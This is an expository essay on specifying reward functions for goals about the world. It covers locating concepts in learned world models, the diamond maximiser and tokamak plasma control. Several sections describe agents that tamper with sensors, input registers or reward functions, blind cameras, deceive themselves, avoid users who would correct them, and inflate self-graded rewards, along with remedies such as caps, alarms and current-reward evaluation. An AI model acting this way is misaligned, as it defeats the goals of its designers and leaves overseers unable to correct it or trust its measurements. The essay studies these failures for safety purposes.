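# Specifying Reward Functions for Goals about the World: Locating a Concept in an Agent's World Model

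## From a goal about the world to a reward function

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an artificial agent perceives or to the situation it is in. The agent then acts to get a high total. People usually start with a goal about the world, stated in everyday or scientific words, such as keeping the plasma in a reactor stable or making as much diamond as possible. Someone has to turn that goal into arithmetic that a computer can carry out, and introductions to the subject tend to assume that someone already has. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), for example, takes the reward function as given and adds in a footnote that designing one is "itself an important engineering problem".

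The problem is harder when the agent plans with a model it has learned for itself. Such an agent predicts the results of its actions as configurations of its own internal variables, and it can score only those configurations. A goal about diamond therefore needs some quantity inside the model that goes up when there is more diamond. The concept-location problem is to find which part of the model, if any, corresponds to the concept used to state the goal. In alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, an older name for tying a goal to a model whose form nobody knows in advance is ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world.

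### Agents, observations and rewards

For example, an agent might have the goal of filling a box with diamond. It controls a robot arm and some laboratory equipment, and it sees the box through an overhead camera. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the world enters a new state, and the agent receives an observation, which here is one camera image. The state is the full condition of the laboratory at that moment, including whatever is at the bottom of the box. The image shows only the top layer of the contents, and only when the light is on.

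Engineers call such a setting partially observable. The standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process, uses two probability rules. The transition rule, p(s′ | s, a), gives the chance of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. The observation rule, p(o | s), gives the chance of each observation o in a given state. A policy is a rule for picking the next action based on the history, meaning all the observations and actions so far. Because chance enters at every step, the same policy can earn different total rewards in different episodes. The agent therefore looks for the policy with the highest expected total, the average over all the ways an episode could go.

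The reward can attach to this scheme at the observation or at the state. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) it is a known function of the observation, so that over n steps the agent seeks to

maximise E[ R(o₁) + R(o₂) + … + R(oₙ) ].

For the box, R(o) might be the share of pixels that a fixed image program classes as diamond. Zhu instead makes the reward depend on the state and the action. Leaving out the action, which does not matter for the box, the agent seeks to

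maximise E[ R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(sₙ) ],

and R(s) could be the grams of diamond in the box. The two rules come apart over something as dull as a lid. Closing it keeps the stones in and the dust out; it also sends R(o) to zero while R(s) stays where it was. Theoretical work often replaces summed reward with a utility function, a rule that ranks whole outcomes by number. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines utility on complete trajectories, hidden states included, which makes both of the sums above special cases.

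"Fill the box with diamond" is plainly a goal about s. Unfortunately nobody can read s off. A simulator stores its own state, and a programmer can look the value up, but a laboratory has no such register. What the agent has instead is a world model, its internal model of how its surroundings behave, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. One configuration of that model, standing for a way the world might be, is a model state. From here on s means a model state, and the agent holds a belief b(s), a probability for each one. Levine sets out how the belief moves. The agent pushes the old belief through the transition rule to get a prediction, then reweights each state by how well it accounts for the new observation:

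predicted b(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all s

new b(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × predicted b(s′)

The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to one. It then scores its situation by averaging the reward over the belief, Σ b(s) R(s). This is the simplest case of the proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) to infer a model of the environment from experience and compute utility from the model.

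Suppose the box held 40 grams of diamond at dusk, and the model assigns a 5 per cent chance that someone empties it overnight. In the dark every image is black whatever the box contains, so by the end of the night the expected reward is 0.95 × 40 = 38 grams. The pixel rule would have given no reward all night. At dawn a slightly fogged camera delivers an image with stones in it. The model gives such an image probability 0.8 if the stones are there and 0.1 if they are not, since a smudge can look like a stone. The probability that the box is full rises to 0.76/0.765, about 99.3 per cent, and the expected reward to 39.7 grams. Hibbard gives the example of judging dogs that were out of sight to be reasonably happy, based on a mental model of them resting in the kitchen.

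The agent computes its belief from past images, so a reward on model states is still a function of the record of what the agent has seen and done. Hibbard defines utility on exactly that record. R(s) differs from R(o) when the agent plans, because R(o) makes it compare plans by the images they would produce, while R(s) makes it compare them by what they would leave in the box. But comparing plans by what is in the box works only if somebody can say which model states have the diamond there.

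### Models people write and models agents learn

In the overnight example, the model state had a label, "grams of diamond", as it would if a programmer had written the model by hand. In chess, Hibbard's example, the designer knows the environment completely and can write the utility function directly in terms of the model. The physical world is too complex for that. Designers know some things about it and the agent must learn the rest, so the goal has to begin as "specifications to be matched to structures in the learned model". Hibbard concludes that designers who know nothing about the environment cannot define a utility function of this kind.

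Two of DeepMind's game-playing programs illustrate the contrast. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of its games. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), had to learn its own model, and it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero's hidden state was trained to predict which moves the search would favour, how the game would turn out, and the immediate reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that this state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". A programmer can look up in AlphaZero's model whether a white pawn stands on e4, but MuZero's hidden state is an array of numbers with no labels to show which of them, if any, represent the pawn.

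Other designs are tied more closely to sensory data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common one, in which the model has a deterministic memory and a random component that represents uncertainty, and uses both to predict the image and the reward. The predicted image has a clear meaning because it is in the same format as the camera's images, but the numbers in the memory and random component have no such clear meaning. Zhu warns against confusing a learned representation with the state of the environment, since the two need not correspond one to one.

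A learned world model may represent physical quantities badly. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three kinds of learned model on simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a simple jointed arm. Some models took the simulator's own variables as input, including position and velocity. Others had to infer these from pixels, and they often got velocity wrong. None of the models solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully, even where the agent scored well. These are toy environments and fairly small models, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems. But it shows that an agent can perform well without representing the relevant physical quantities accurately.

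Learned models remain attractive, partly because an agent can learn the dynamics of its surroundings once and reuse them under a new reward function, as Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. In principle, the agent could learn its way around the laboratory first, and someone could specify the goal about the diamond later. But that goal would have to refer to something in the learned model, and the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Levine also raises the possibility of a mind that divides the world into concepts that human concepts cannot express.

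### The diamond maximiser

To study the location problem, theorists wanted a goal that raised as few other problems as possible. *Diamond maximizer*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, sets the task of describing a program that would make about as much diamond as physics permits if run on a computer with practically unlimited power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Any nucleus with six protons counts as a carbon atom, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bound in this way, measured by clocks travelling with the atoms.

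Diamond is a useful example because its definition fits in a sentence and hardly anyone would dispute it. If someone tried to specify human welfare and failed, it would be hard to tell why, since people disagree about welfare and it may be too intricate to write down. If nobody can write the program even for diamond, and even with unlimited computing power, then the complexity of human values cannot be the whole explanation. Arbital also describes a simpler version, the "unreflective" diamond maximiser, which runs on a computer sealed off from the world it acts on and meets no other agents whose choices it would have to outguess. The main difficulty left in that version is plausibly ontology identification.

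A reader commenting on Arbital's account of that difficulty objected that the diamond goal is so simple that it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and label the parts that are diamond. The commenter thought this strategy was a dead end for the goals people really have, and nearly as obvious a dead end for diamond. This is a good objection to hand-coding, but it doesn't solve the location problem, and the commenter granted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) posed that problem without using the diamond example, asking how to build systems that pursue goals about the state of the environment rather than about their sensory data.

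### What diamond is, and where the model keeps it

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two problems for the designer, which it calls the unknown substrate and the unknown representation. With an unknown substrate, the designer doesn't know what the world is made of. A carbon atom has six protons and a proton consists of quarks, but quarks may consist of something physicists haven't found, so a definition of diamond in today's terms could fail to fit a better physics. With an unknown representation, the designer may know exactly what diamond is but not know how to find it inside the agent's model.

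A companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, describes the same pair as binding a goal to an unknown territory and to an unknown map. In the tutorial, a programmer looks into the model and finds ones and zeroes, but understands only the part that represents the webcam's pixels. The programmer could show the webcam some graphite and then a diamond, and note which parts of the model respond, but these notes become useless when the agent revises its representation to save computation.

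Either difficulty can occur without the other. A programmer who writes an atomic simulation by hand knows how it represents carbon, because the programmer chose the format, but any mistake in the atomic theory becomes a mistake in the goal. A programmer with a complete and correct physics would still not know how MuZero's array of numbers represents carbon.

Arbital expects the unknown representation to cause trouble much sooner, since an agent is likely to find a more efficient way of encoding diamond long before it discovers anything new about what diamond is. A one-carat stone weighs a fifth of a gram and holds about 10²² carbon atoms, too many for any practical model to list. Arbital supposes that a realistic agent would keep something like a map with several levels, using wing shapes when it thinks about aerodynamics and atoms when it thinks about chemistry. Most levels of such a map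 have no atoms to count. Diamond might appear there as the material an object is made of, as a cluster of properties such as hardness and sparkle, or not as a separate thing at all.

### Three stages, and a box

Getting from the sentence to the reward takes three stages. First, a domain expert defines the quantity. This expert needs to know the subject of the goal, but not necessarily the agent's internals. For the box, a mineralogist might choose the number of carbon atoms inside it that are bound to four other carbon atoms. This number, D, is a fact about the world, defined without reference to a camera or a model.

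The next step is to locate D in the model by finding a function f of model states that is high when the worlds those states represent contain a lot of diamond and low when they do not. Such an f may not exist. If a model was trained only to predict images, it could represent diamond and cut glass in the same way, and then no function of its variables could distinguish them.

The last stage is to set R(s) = f(s), average over the belief, and search for the policy with the highest expected total. This stage does not correct a mistake in D, so even a flawless planner will fill the box with the wrong thing. A mistake in f is harder to catch, because the mineralogist cannot read the model and the engineer who can may know little about minerals. The search also makes a mistake in f matter more, because it favours plans that lead to high values of f, including values that are mistakenly high.

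The box closely resembles an example in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, where the goal is to have one apricot on a plate, a video camera films the room, and a person presses a reward button when they see the apricot. Arbital represents the hidden facts about the environment as variables E₁ to Eₙ and defines the goal in terms of E₁ alone, while what the agent perceives depends on the environment in a complicated way. In the laboratory, E₁ is the amount of diamond in the box. The other variables cover the lamp, the lid, the position of the arm and the condition of the lens, and the camera image depends on all of the variables. People can open the box and test its contents, while the agent gets the images, a record of its own actions, and whatever people tell it.

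## Rewards computed from sensor readings

Engineers cannot interpret most of a learned world model, but they can read the camera images and counts it predicts. The simplest way to specify a goal is therefore to install a sensor that counts the desired thing, such as diamonds, and reward the agent for a high count. Engineers then don't have to find which of the model's internal variables represent diamonds. However, the count is only a proxy for the quantity people want, and the two can differ.

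### A paperclip counter

Paperclips are easy to count, unlike quantities that have no sensor and that only an experiment could estimate. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) imagines a very capable future agent that makes paperclips. A sensor at the place of production counts them. At every time step, it sends the count to memory cells called input registers in the agent's computer, which is some distance away.

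Holtman allows for a model that is almost a black box. The designer of the learning system has to supply one way into it, a function called srp that takes a model state and extracts the sensor readings belonging to it. These have to agree roughly with the real readings, both now and one step after any action the agent might take. Everything else in the model can stay unreadable. The reward function then picks the paperclip count out of the predicted readings:

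R(s, a, s′) = clip_sensor_signal(s′)

The function takes the next model state, s′, as its input but uses only the predicted content of the registers from that state. It therefore belongs with R(o) rather than with rewards on states.

Holtman calls the result an "input register value optimizer". An agent with an accurate model can find three ways to raise the value: making more paperclips, altering the sensor so that it sends higher counts, or altering its own computer so that high counts appear in the registers directly. Altering the computer is the most dangerous, because the agent has almost no reason to preserve the hardware between its input and output registers, and its safety software may be running there. An agent whose model is too crude to represent the wiring would stick to making paperclips.

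Tampering can also pay absurdly well. A factory might turn out a few thousand clips per step, while a corrupted register might report 10^10000, so even a 1 per cent chance of success would outweigh any amount of honest work. Holtman's first remedy is to cap the reward:

R(s, a, s′) = min(M, clip_sensor_signal(s′))

The cap M is a high estimate of the most the agent could ever produce in one step, say 5,000. Suppose honest production earns 4,000 per step and failed tampering earns nothing. A tampering plan with a 1 per cent chance of success is then worth at most 50 per step on average, so the agent makes paperclips. But a plan with a 99 per cent chance is worth up to 4,950, and the agent will choose it unless carrying it out takes too many resources. The cap therefore stops the agent from choosing plans that are very unlikely to succeed, but Holtman expects it to suppress tampering altogether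 only in some cases.

Lowering the cap M would help more. With M at 4,000, tampering earns 3,960, which is less than honest work earns, but the agent then has no reason to improve its methods. M also has to remain suitable for the agent's whole lifetime, and Holtman would let people revise it through a terminal for replacing the reward function.

A further remedy is to put burglar alarms around the sensor and the computer and subtract a penalty whenever one goes off. Let B be the most reward the agent could collect under the cap over its whole life. If the penalty is 200B, a plan with a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200B = 2B, which outweighs the gain of at most B. But the alarm is one more sensor, and Holtman concedes that a highly intelligent agent might find an easy way to fool it. Very high penalties may also lead the agent to divert effort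 into building defences around the alarmed zones, which could endanger bystanders.

### Two plans for the diamond box

In the diamond box, the camera is the sensor. Let R(o) be 1 when the image shows diamond and R(s) be 1 when the box contains it, with a penalty for the plan subtracted from both. For simplicity, assume that without interference the camera shows diamond exactly when diamond is in the box. The honest plan is to obtain diamond and put it in the box, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and has a penalty of 0.1. The alternative is to fix a picture of diamond in front of the camera. This produces an image of diamond with probability 0.99, has a penalty of 0.01 and leaves the box empty.

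| Plan | Chance of the right image | Chance of diamond in the box | Cost | Score under R(o) | Score under R(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain diamond | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Put up a picture | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

Putting up the picture scores far higher than the alternatives under R(o), but worse than doing nothing under R(s). The agent has the same model in both cases and predicts equally well that the box behind the picture will be empty, but under R(o) that prediction doesn't affect the score.

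A cap of 1 would change nothing, since the reward never exceeds 1. R(o) would favour the honest plan only if using the picture lowered the reward by more than 0.29. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some action always produces a reading worth 1, and that honest actions receive at most r on average, with r below 1. Then manipulating the reading beats working honestly by at least 1 − r at every step, however much the agent values the future. The proof assumes that manipulation is always available and never fails. Holtman's alarms are meant to make that assumption false.

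### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau had already generalized the trick with the picture in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a program that the box runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At first the program passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that delivers any observation the agent chooses.

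A reinforcement-learning agent, which receives its reward as part of the observation, will program the box to report the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it could earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which generously grants the agent a full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore turns to the box, at the latest, once

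P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.7, as in the table, the threshold is about 77 per cent, and exploration can raise the agent's confidence past that. If honest work earned 0.99, the agent would have to be 99 per cent sure. A cap close to the honest level of reward therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations and an agent that tries to predict its observations correctly. Both have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer observe the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify only its reward and keep observing everything else. It may also remain active. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can rewrite the agent's code, then under certain conditions its best strategy is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

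A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, is the one design that avoids constant use of the box. It learns nothing about the outside world from the output of a program it wrote itself. However, this design is of little use to someone who wants diamond.

### Rewards on inferred states

Hibbard proposed computing utility from a learned model in response to the delusion box. He gives two worked examples in which the agent has such a box and leaves it off. In the simpler one, the world contains a hidden switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent sees the switch through a sensor that it can override, and it earns 1 whenever its previous action matched the switch's current position. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the remaining one, for an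 average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overrides the sensor, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5.

For this to work, the agent's model has to represent the switch and the reading separately. Hibbard shows how the agent could learn to do this. When it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value.

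Hibbard's examples are tiny, and he presents them as demonstrations, without a proof for agents in general. They also reward the agent for tracking a variable, so going blind directly lowers its reward. In the diamond box example, by contrast, an agent with R(s) rejects the picture because it adds no diamond, and the agent needs the camera only to guide the arm. Once the box was full and the agent had nothing more to do, it might have no reason to keep the camera from going dark. Hibbard notes a similar limit in deterministic worlds, where an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer gains anything from looking.

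Hibbard's approach works only if the record from which the agent infers the state includes the agent's own actions. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the box contains diamond. Using the overnight example's probabilities of 0.8 with diamond and 0.1 without, an image of stones raises that belief to 0.16/0.24, or 67 per cent. If the agent has put up the picture, the same image has probability 0.99 whether or not the box contains diamond, so the belief stays at 20 per cent. An agent that left its actions out of the record would still use the first calculation after putting up the picture, and would wrongly raise its belief to 67 per cent.

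The goal must also match exactly one thing in the model. In Hibbard's other example, the specification refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and the learned model happens to contain only one such variable. If there had been none or several, the agent would have failed or kept searching for a match. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for matching specifications to a model exists, and doesn't describe it in detail. That is reasonable for a paper about delusion boxes, but it treats the concept-location problem as solved.

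### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

An agent that cannot gain reward from a false image might still gain it by changing the rule that computes the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish reward-function tampering from input tampering. In reward-function tampering, the agent improperly influences the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that people use to train that program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program unchanged but corrupts the information it receives.

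An agent can tamper with its reward function or with its observations, and both appear in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds. In one version, two squares of the grid hold the reward function's settings, +1 or −1 for each kind of object, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its square. The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, and visiting a user corrects them. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both to +1, then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In another version, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view. The agent gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

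The camera still works normally with the picture in front of it, since it shows whatever is there. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the relation between the reading and the features of the world that matter to the task. Under this definition, using the picture is input tampering. So are both of the paperclip agent's tricks, because in each case the unaltered reward program receives a false count.

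A reward function computed from observations could in principle avoid input tampering if it depended on the whole history of actions and images. In the grid world, it could give reward only if the agent moved up, then right, and then stopped. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, someone who could write such a reward function could usually program the behaviour directly.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

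The remedy for reward-function tampering is to have the agent score every predicted future with the reward function it has now. Write Rₜ for the function in force at time t. An agent that plans for the rewards it will receive chooses, at time k, the plan that maximises

E[ Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + … ],

whereas the safer design maximises

E[ Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + … ].

Suppose the agent could rewrite its reward function to give a reward of 1 for an empty box. The upper formula assigns this plan a very high value, but the lower formula assigns it zero because the current reward function rewards diamond and the plan produces none.

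The same reasoning applies to self-deception. If the agent put up the picture and then erased its memory of doing so, its later self would see the picture, believe that the box was full and compute a high expected reward. But the agent chooses its plan using its present model, which predicts an empty box. The later self's mistaken belief does not enter the calculation, so the agent would use resources on the picture and gain nothing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) offers a human parallel. A person who foresees that methamphetamine would destroy their concern for health and family has a reason not to take it, because they judge that future by what they care about today.

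*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, 2016) formally models an agent whose actions can change its later policy or utility function. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), self-modification is harmless when the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function, but dangerous when the agent is "hedonistic", meaning that it uses whatever utility function it will have by then. Hibbard's earlier paper proves that an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement will keep its utility function, provided the environment cannot read or rewrite its program.

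This is a strong argument, but it applies to whichever reward function the agent starts with, so it supports R(s) only if the agent already has R(s). An agent with R(o) has no reason to rewrite R(o), but it still has a strong reason to put up the picture, because R(o) gives that plan 0.98. Hibbard remarks that the proposition does not depend on model-based utility.

An agent can also protect its reward function from correction. In the grid world, an agent that considers how a new reward function would change its later behaviour doesn't change the settings, but it also avoids the user who would correct them. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions. This variant doesn't avoid the user or change the settings. Similarly, an agent that considers how a revised world model would change its later choices may have a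 reason to keep the old model, even if the new one would be more accurate.

Even the better-behaved variant depends on assumptions. One is that the reward function does not itself affect the world. If others can inspect it, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For agents that look ahead to later reward functions, changing the reward function must also not give the agent new information. Otherwise, an agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

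The argument also does not cover systems that do not plan in this way. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour brought in reward, including falsifying the reading if that brought in more. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) placed an agent in a grid world where it was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the episode ended when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both, collecting the reward twice. Heath (2026) re-examined the released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and put the rate of this behaviour at 91.5 per cent.

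Africa and Ting found something similar in two small language models. When a model's own grade for its work set its reward, the grades rose without a matching rise in quality. On a summarising task, one model's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the model still graded itself but an outside score set the reward, it overrated its work by much less. In both studies the researchers had built in an easy way to cheat, so the results provide little evidence about how readily a system would find one outside such experiments. They do show that a system in ordinary training will exploit one that it finds.

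### Which states contain diamond

Everitt and colleagues also examine Hibbard's proposal, which they call belief-based rewards because the reward function takes the agent's belief about the world as its input. They conclude that it solves input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief whether the agent has done its task. Otherwise the agent can get high reward by reaching beliefs from which the function wrongly infers success. In the diamond box, a function that classified "picture in front of the lens" as diamond would again give the picture plan 0.98, even though the function would still have the form R(s). The agent's belief must also be accurate. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

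The remaining step would be fairly easy for the kind of model Holtman describes, whose state is a list of physical objects, each with an estimated position and motion. An engineer could count the diamonds on the list, although misleading sensor readings might still put the wrong objects on it. MuZero's hidden state contains no such list, so before R(s) can reward diamond in a model like that, somebody has to specify which of its states represent a world with diamond in it.

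## Defining the quantity: what domain experts supply

Before anyone can look for diamond in a world model, someone has to define how much diamond a given world contains. The mineralogist's number D counts the carbon atoms in the box that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, but this also counts many atoms in butyl rubber, the material of many inner tubes. Butyl rubber consists almost entirely of a chain molecule in which one carbon atom in four has four carbon neighbours, so a kilogram of it scores about as much as 210 grams of diamond. An agent with a small budget would therefore fill the box with inner tubes instead of diamond.

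### What counts, where and when

A chemist could close this gap by counting an atom only if it belongs to a crystal at least a thousandth of a millimetre across with diamond's cubic lattice. The lattice requirement also rules out lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon in which every atom has four carbon neighbours but the layers stack differently. Whether to exclude lonsdaleite depends on what the diamond is for, since a maker of abrasives might be glad of it but a jeweller probably would not. The size requirement means that an agent growing a crystal gets no credit until the crystal reaches the minimum size.

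Atoms on the surface of a crystal lack at least one neighbour. They make up about one atom in two million in a cube a millimetre wide, but about one in ten in a cube five nanometres wide, so leaving them out of the count penalises diamond dust. Each nitrogen impurity lowers the count by five, because it replaces one carbon atom and leaves that atom's four neighbours with three carbon bonds each. One nitrogen atom per thousand therefore lowers a stone's score by half a per cent, although its weight hardly changes.

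The choice of region determines whether the agent can raise D by moving diamond instead of making it. If D covers only the box, the agent can raise it by taking the diamond-tipped drills from the workshop next door. If D covers the whole building, moving the drills within the building doesn't change it. Arbital's diamond maximiser counts diamond over the entire universe, which removes the incentive to move it around but puts everything within the scope of the agent's goal.

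Someone also has to choose when to count, and how to compare a safe plan with a risky one. Suppose the agent has ten days. It can buy 20 grams of stones and put them in the box at the start. Or it can spend the money on a reactor that delivers 50 grams at the end of day eight with probability 0.5, and nothing otherwise.

| What the score measures | Buy | Grow | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected grams at the end of day ten | 20 | 25 | Grow |
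| Expected gram-days over the ten days | 200 | 50 | Buy |
| Chance of at least 15 grams at the end | 1.0 | 0.5 | Buy |

All three are reasonable readings of "fill the box with diamond". A gram-day is one gram in the box for one day. Arbital's definition works the same way, adding up the time that atoms spend bound. Over T days, buying yields 20T gram-days and growing yields 25(T − 8), so growing scores higher if the experiment runs for more than 40 days. The choice of row depends on what somebody needs rather than on carbon chemistry. They may need the stones on a particular date, or they may need to be certain of getting some stones.

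The definition also has to cover what the agent must not sacrifice, such as the reactor, the electricity budget or the neighbours' drills. The simplest method is to subtract points for damage, but then enough diamond can outweigh any damage. If a gram earns 1 point and wrecking the microscope loses 50, the agent will wreck it to gain 51 grams. An absolute ban on damage would forbid every plan, because every plan carries some tiny chance of a fire. In practice the ban becomes a limit on the probability of damage, and someone has to choose that limit.

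### What the expert knows and does not know

Besides a definition, experts supply knowledge of how measurements can go wrong and which values are plausible. A gemmologist knows that moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon, conducts heat well enough to register as diamond on jewellers' thermal probes, and that a Raman spectrometer, which measures how a crystal scatters laser light, can tell the two apart. Diamond weighs about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre, so a one-litre box cannot hold more than about 3.5 kilograms, and an estimate of 10 kilograms must be wrong. Such a limit would be a sensible basis for a cap of the kind Holtman proposed for paperclips.

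The engineer still has to find out which numbers inside a learned model stand for diamond. An expert can label examples for a classifier or judge the agent's results, but has no special insight into the model's variables. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that people may attach rewards to situations as they picture them, and these need not match the states a machine constructs from its observations. A learning system then has to work out both the person's states and the reward for each.

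### A reward for shaping plasma

Nuclear fusion is a well-documented case of experts defining a physical goal in detail. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel containing plasma, a gas hot enough for electrons to separate from their atoms. Magnetic coils hold the plasma away from the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Ten thousand times a second, the network takes in magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils.

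An operator might ask for "a tall plasma with this outline". That takes some defining, since no sensor measures the outline directly. Physicists define it as the last closed flux surface, the outermost magnetic surface that closes on itself, and they infer its position from magnetic readings by solving the equations for a plasma in balance. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides by the plasma physicist on the project, lists 18 quantities that can enter the reward. Among them are:

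- the total current in the plasma, in amperes;
- elongation, which is the plasma's height divided by its width;
- the distance in metres from target points to the last closed flux surface;
- the distance to the requested X-points, places where the magnetic field in the plane of the cross-section falls to zero;
- a penalty for exceeding the voltage limits.

The team turned these into one number in two steps. It first converted each error into a quality between 0 and 1, after merging the errors at 32 points along the outline into one. A follow-up by many of the same researchers, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describes a curve with two settings, "good" and "bad". For an error x it amounts to

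q(x) = min(1, 2 / (1 + exp(2.94 (x − good)/(bad − good)))).

The original settings for the outline were 0.5 and 5 centimetres, so an error of 0.5 centimetres or less earns full marks, 2 centimetres earns about 0.55, and 5 centimetres earns 0.1. The curve flattens at large errors but never reaches zero, so an agent early in training still gets some signal about which way to improve.

The second step combines the qualities. One rule the team used is a weighted average whose weights depend on the qualities themselves:

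R = Σ wᵢ qᵢ exp(α qᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(α qᵢ).

This is an ordinary weighted average when α is zero, but the worst component dominates when α is well below zero. For example, with two equally important components and α = −5, a controller that scores 1.0 on current and 0.2 on shape gets about 0.21 overall, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.6. An ordinary average would give both controllers 0.6. This partly addresses the problem of the wrecked microscope, because excellent results on one objective can no longer make up for a disaster on another. The team also stopped any simulated run that broke an operating limit and gave it a large negative reward.

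In the first full test on the real machine, Degrave and colleagues considered errors within 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres a reasonable aim. The controller's typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. Other controllers trained in the same way held a plasma almost twice as tall as it was wide, and moved two X-points from 34 centimetres apart to 6.6 centimetres apart. One kept two separate plasmas in the vessel throughout the 200-millisecond test. Its reward specified each plasma's position and current but not its shape.

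Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying as little as possible, so that the learning algorithm can find its own solution. This sometimes worked well. For example, a controller asked only for a given position and current made the plasma rounder, which removed its tendency to drift vertically. But until the team added a reward component for keeping the currents in two central coils similar, the controller got the effect it needed from other coils and put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. Felici reports that the reward took some trial and error before one version worked for most cases. The controllers still came with no guarantee against disruptions, in which the plasma collapses.

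The reward was a function of the simulator's state, and the physicists who wrote the simulator had named its variables, so the training code could look up the position of the last closed flux surface. Tracey and colleagues note that nothing computes the reward during an actual experiment; the network only has to act on its sensor readings. The project is therefore strong evidence that experts can define a complicated physical goal well enough for reinforcement learning. It provides little evidence about how to locate a concept in an agent's world model, because the physicists had already solved that problem here when they wrote the simulator.

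### How exacting the definition should be

A reward can define the goal correctly and still be hard to learn from. Tracey and colleagues tightened the settings for the outline to 0 and 2.5 centimetres. In a simple simulated task, where the plasma started in the right shape and had to stay there, the average error fell from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres. They then tried equally strict settings for the X-points in a harder task that required bringing two X-points together. Controllers trained with the strict reward from the start mostly failed, and their X-point error averaged 1.20 centimetres, compared with 0.67 under the original reward. Training with the lenient reward and then switching to the strict one reduced the error to 0.29. Each version of the reward is highest for a perfect plasma, but under the strict one an untrained controller gets almost no reward for being roughly right.

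Researchers have since demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning for several other tokamaks, including EAST and HL-3 in China. For DIII-D in the United States, *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) again used a physics simulator for training. A team in Princeton has tested a control framework called PACMAN in five experiments on a real fusion machine. People still set the framework's goals, according to *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026).

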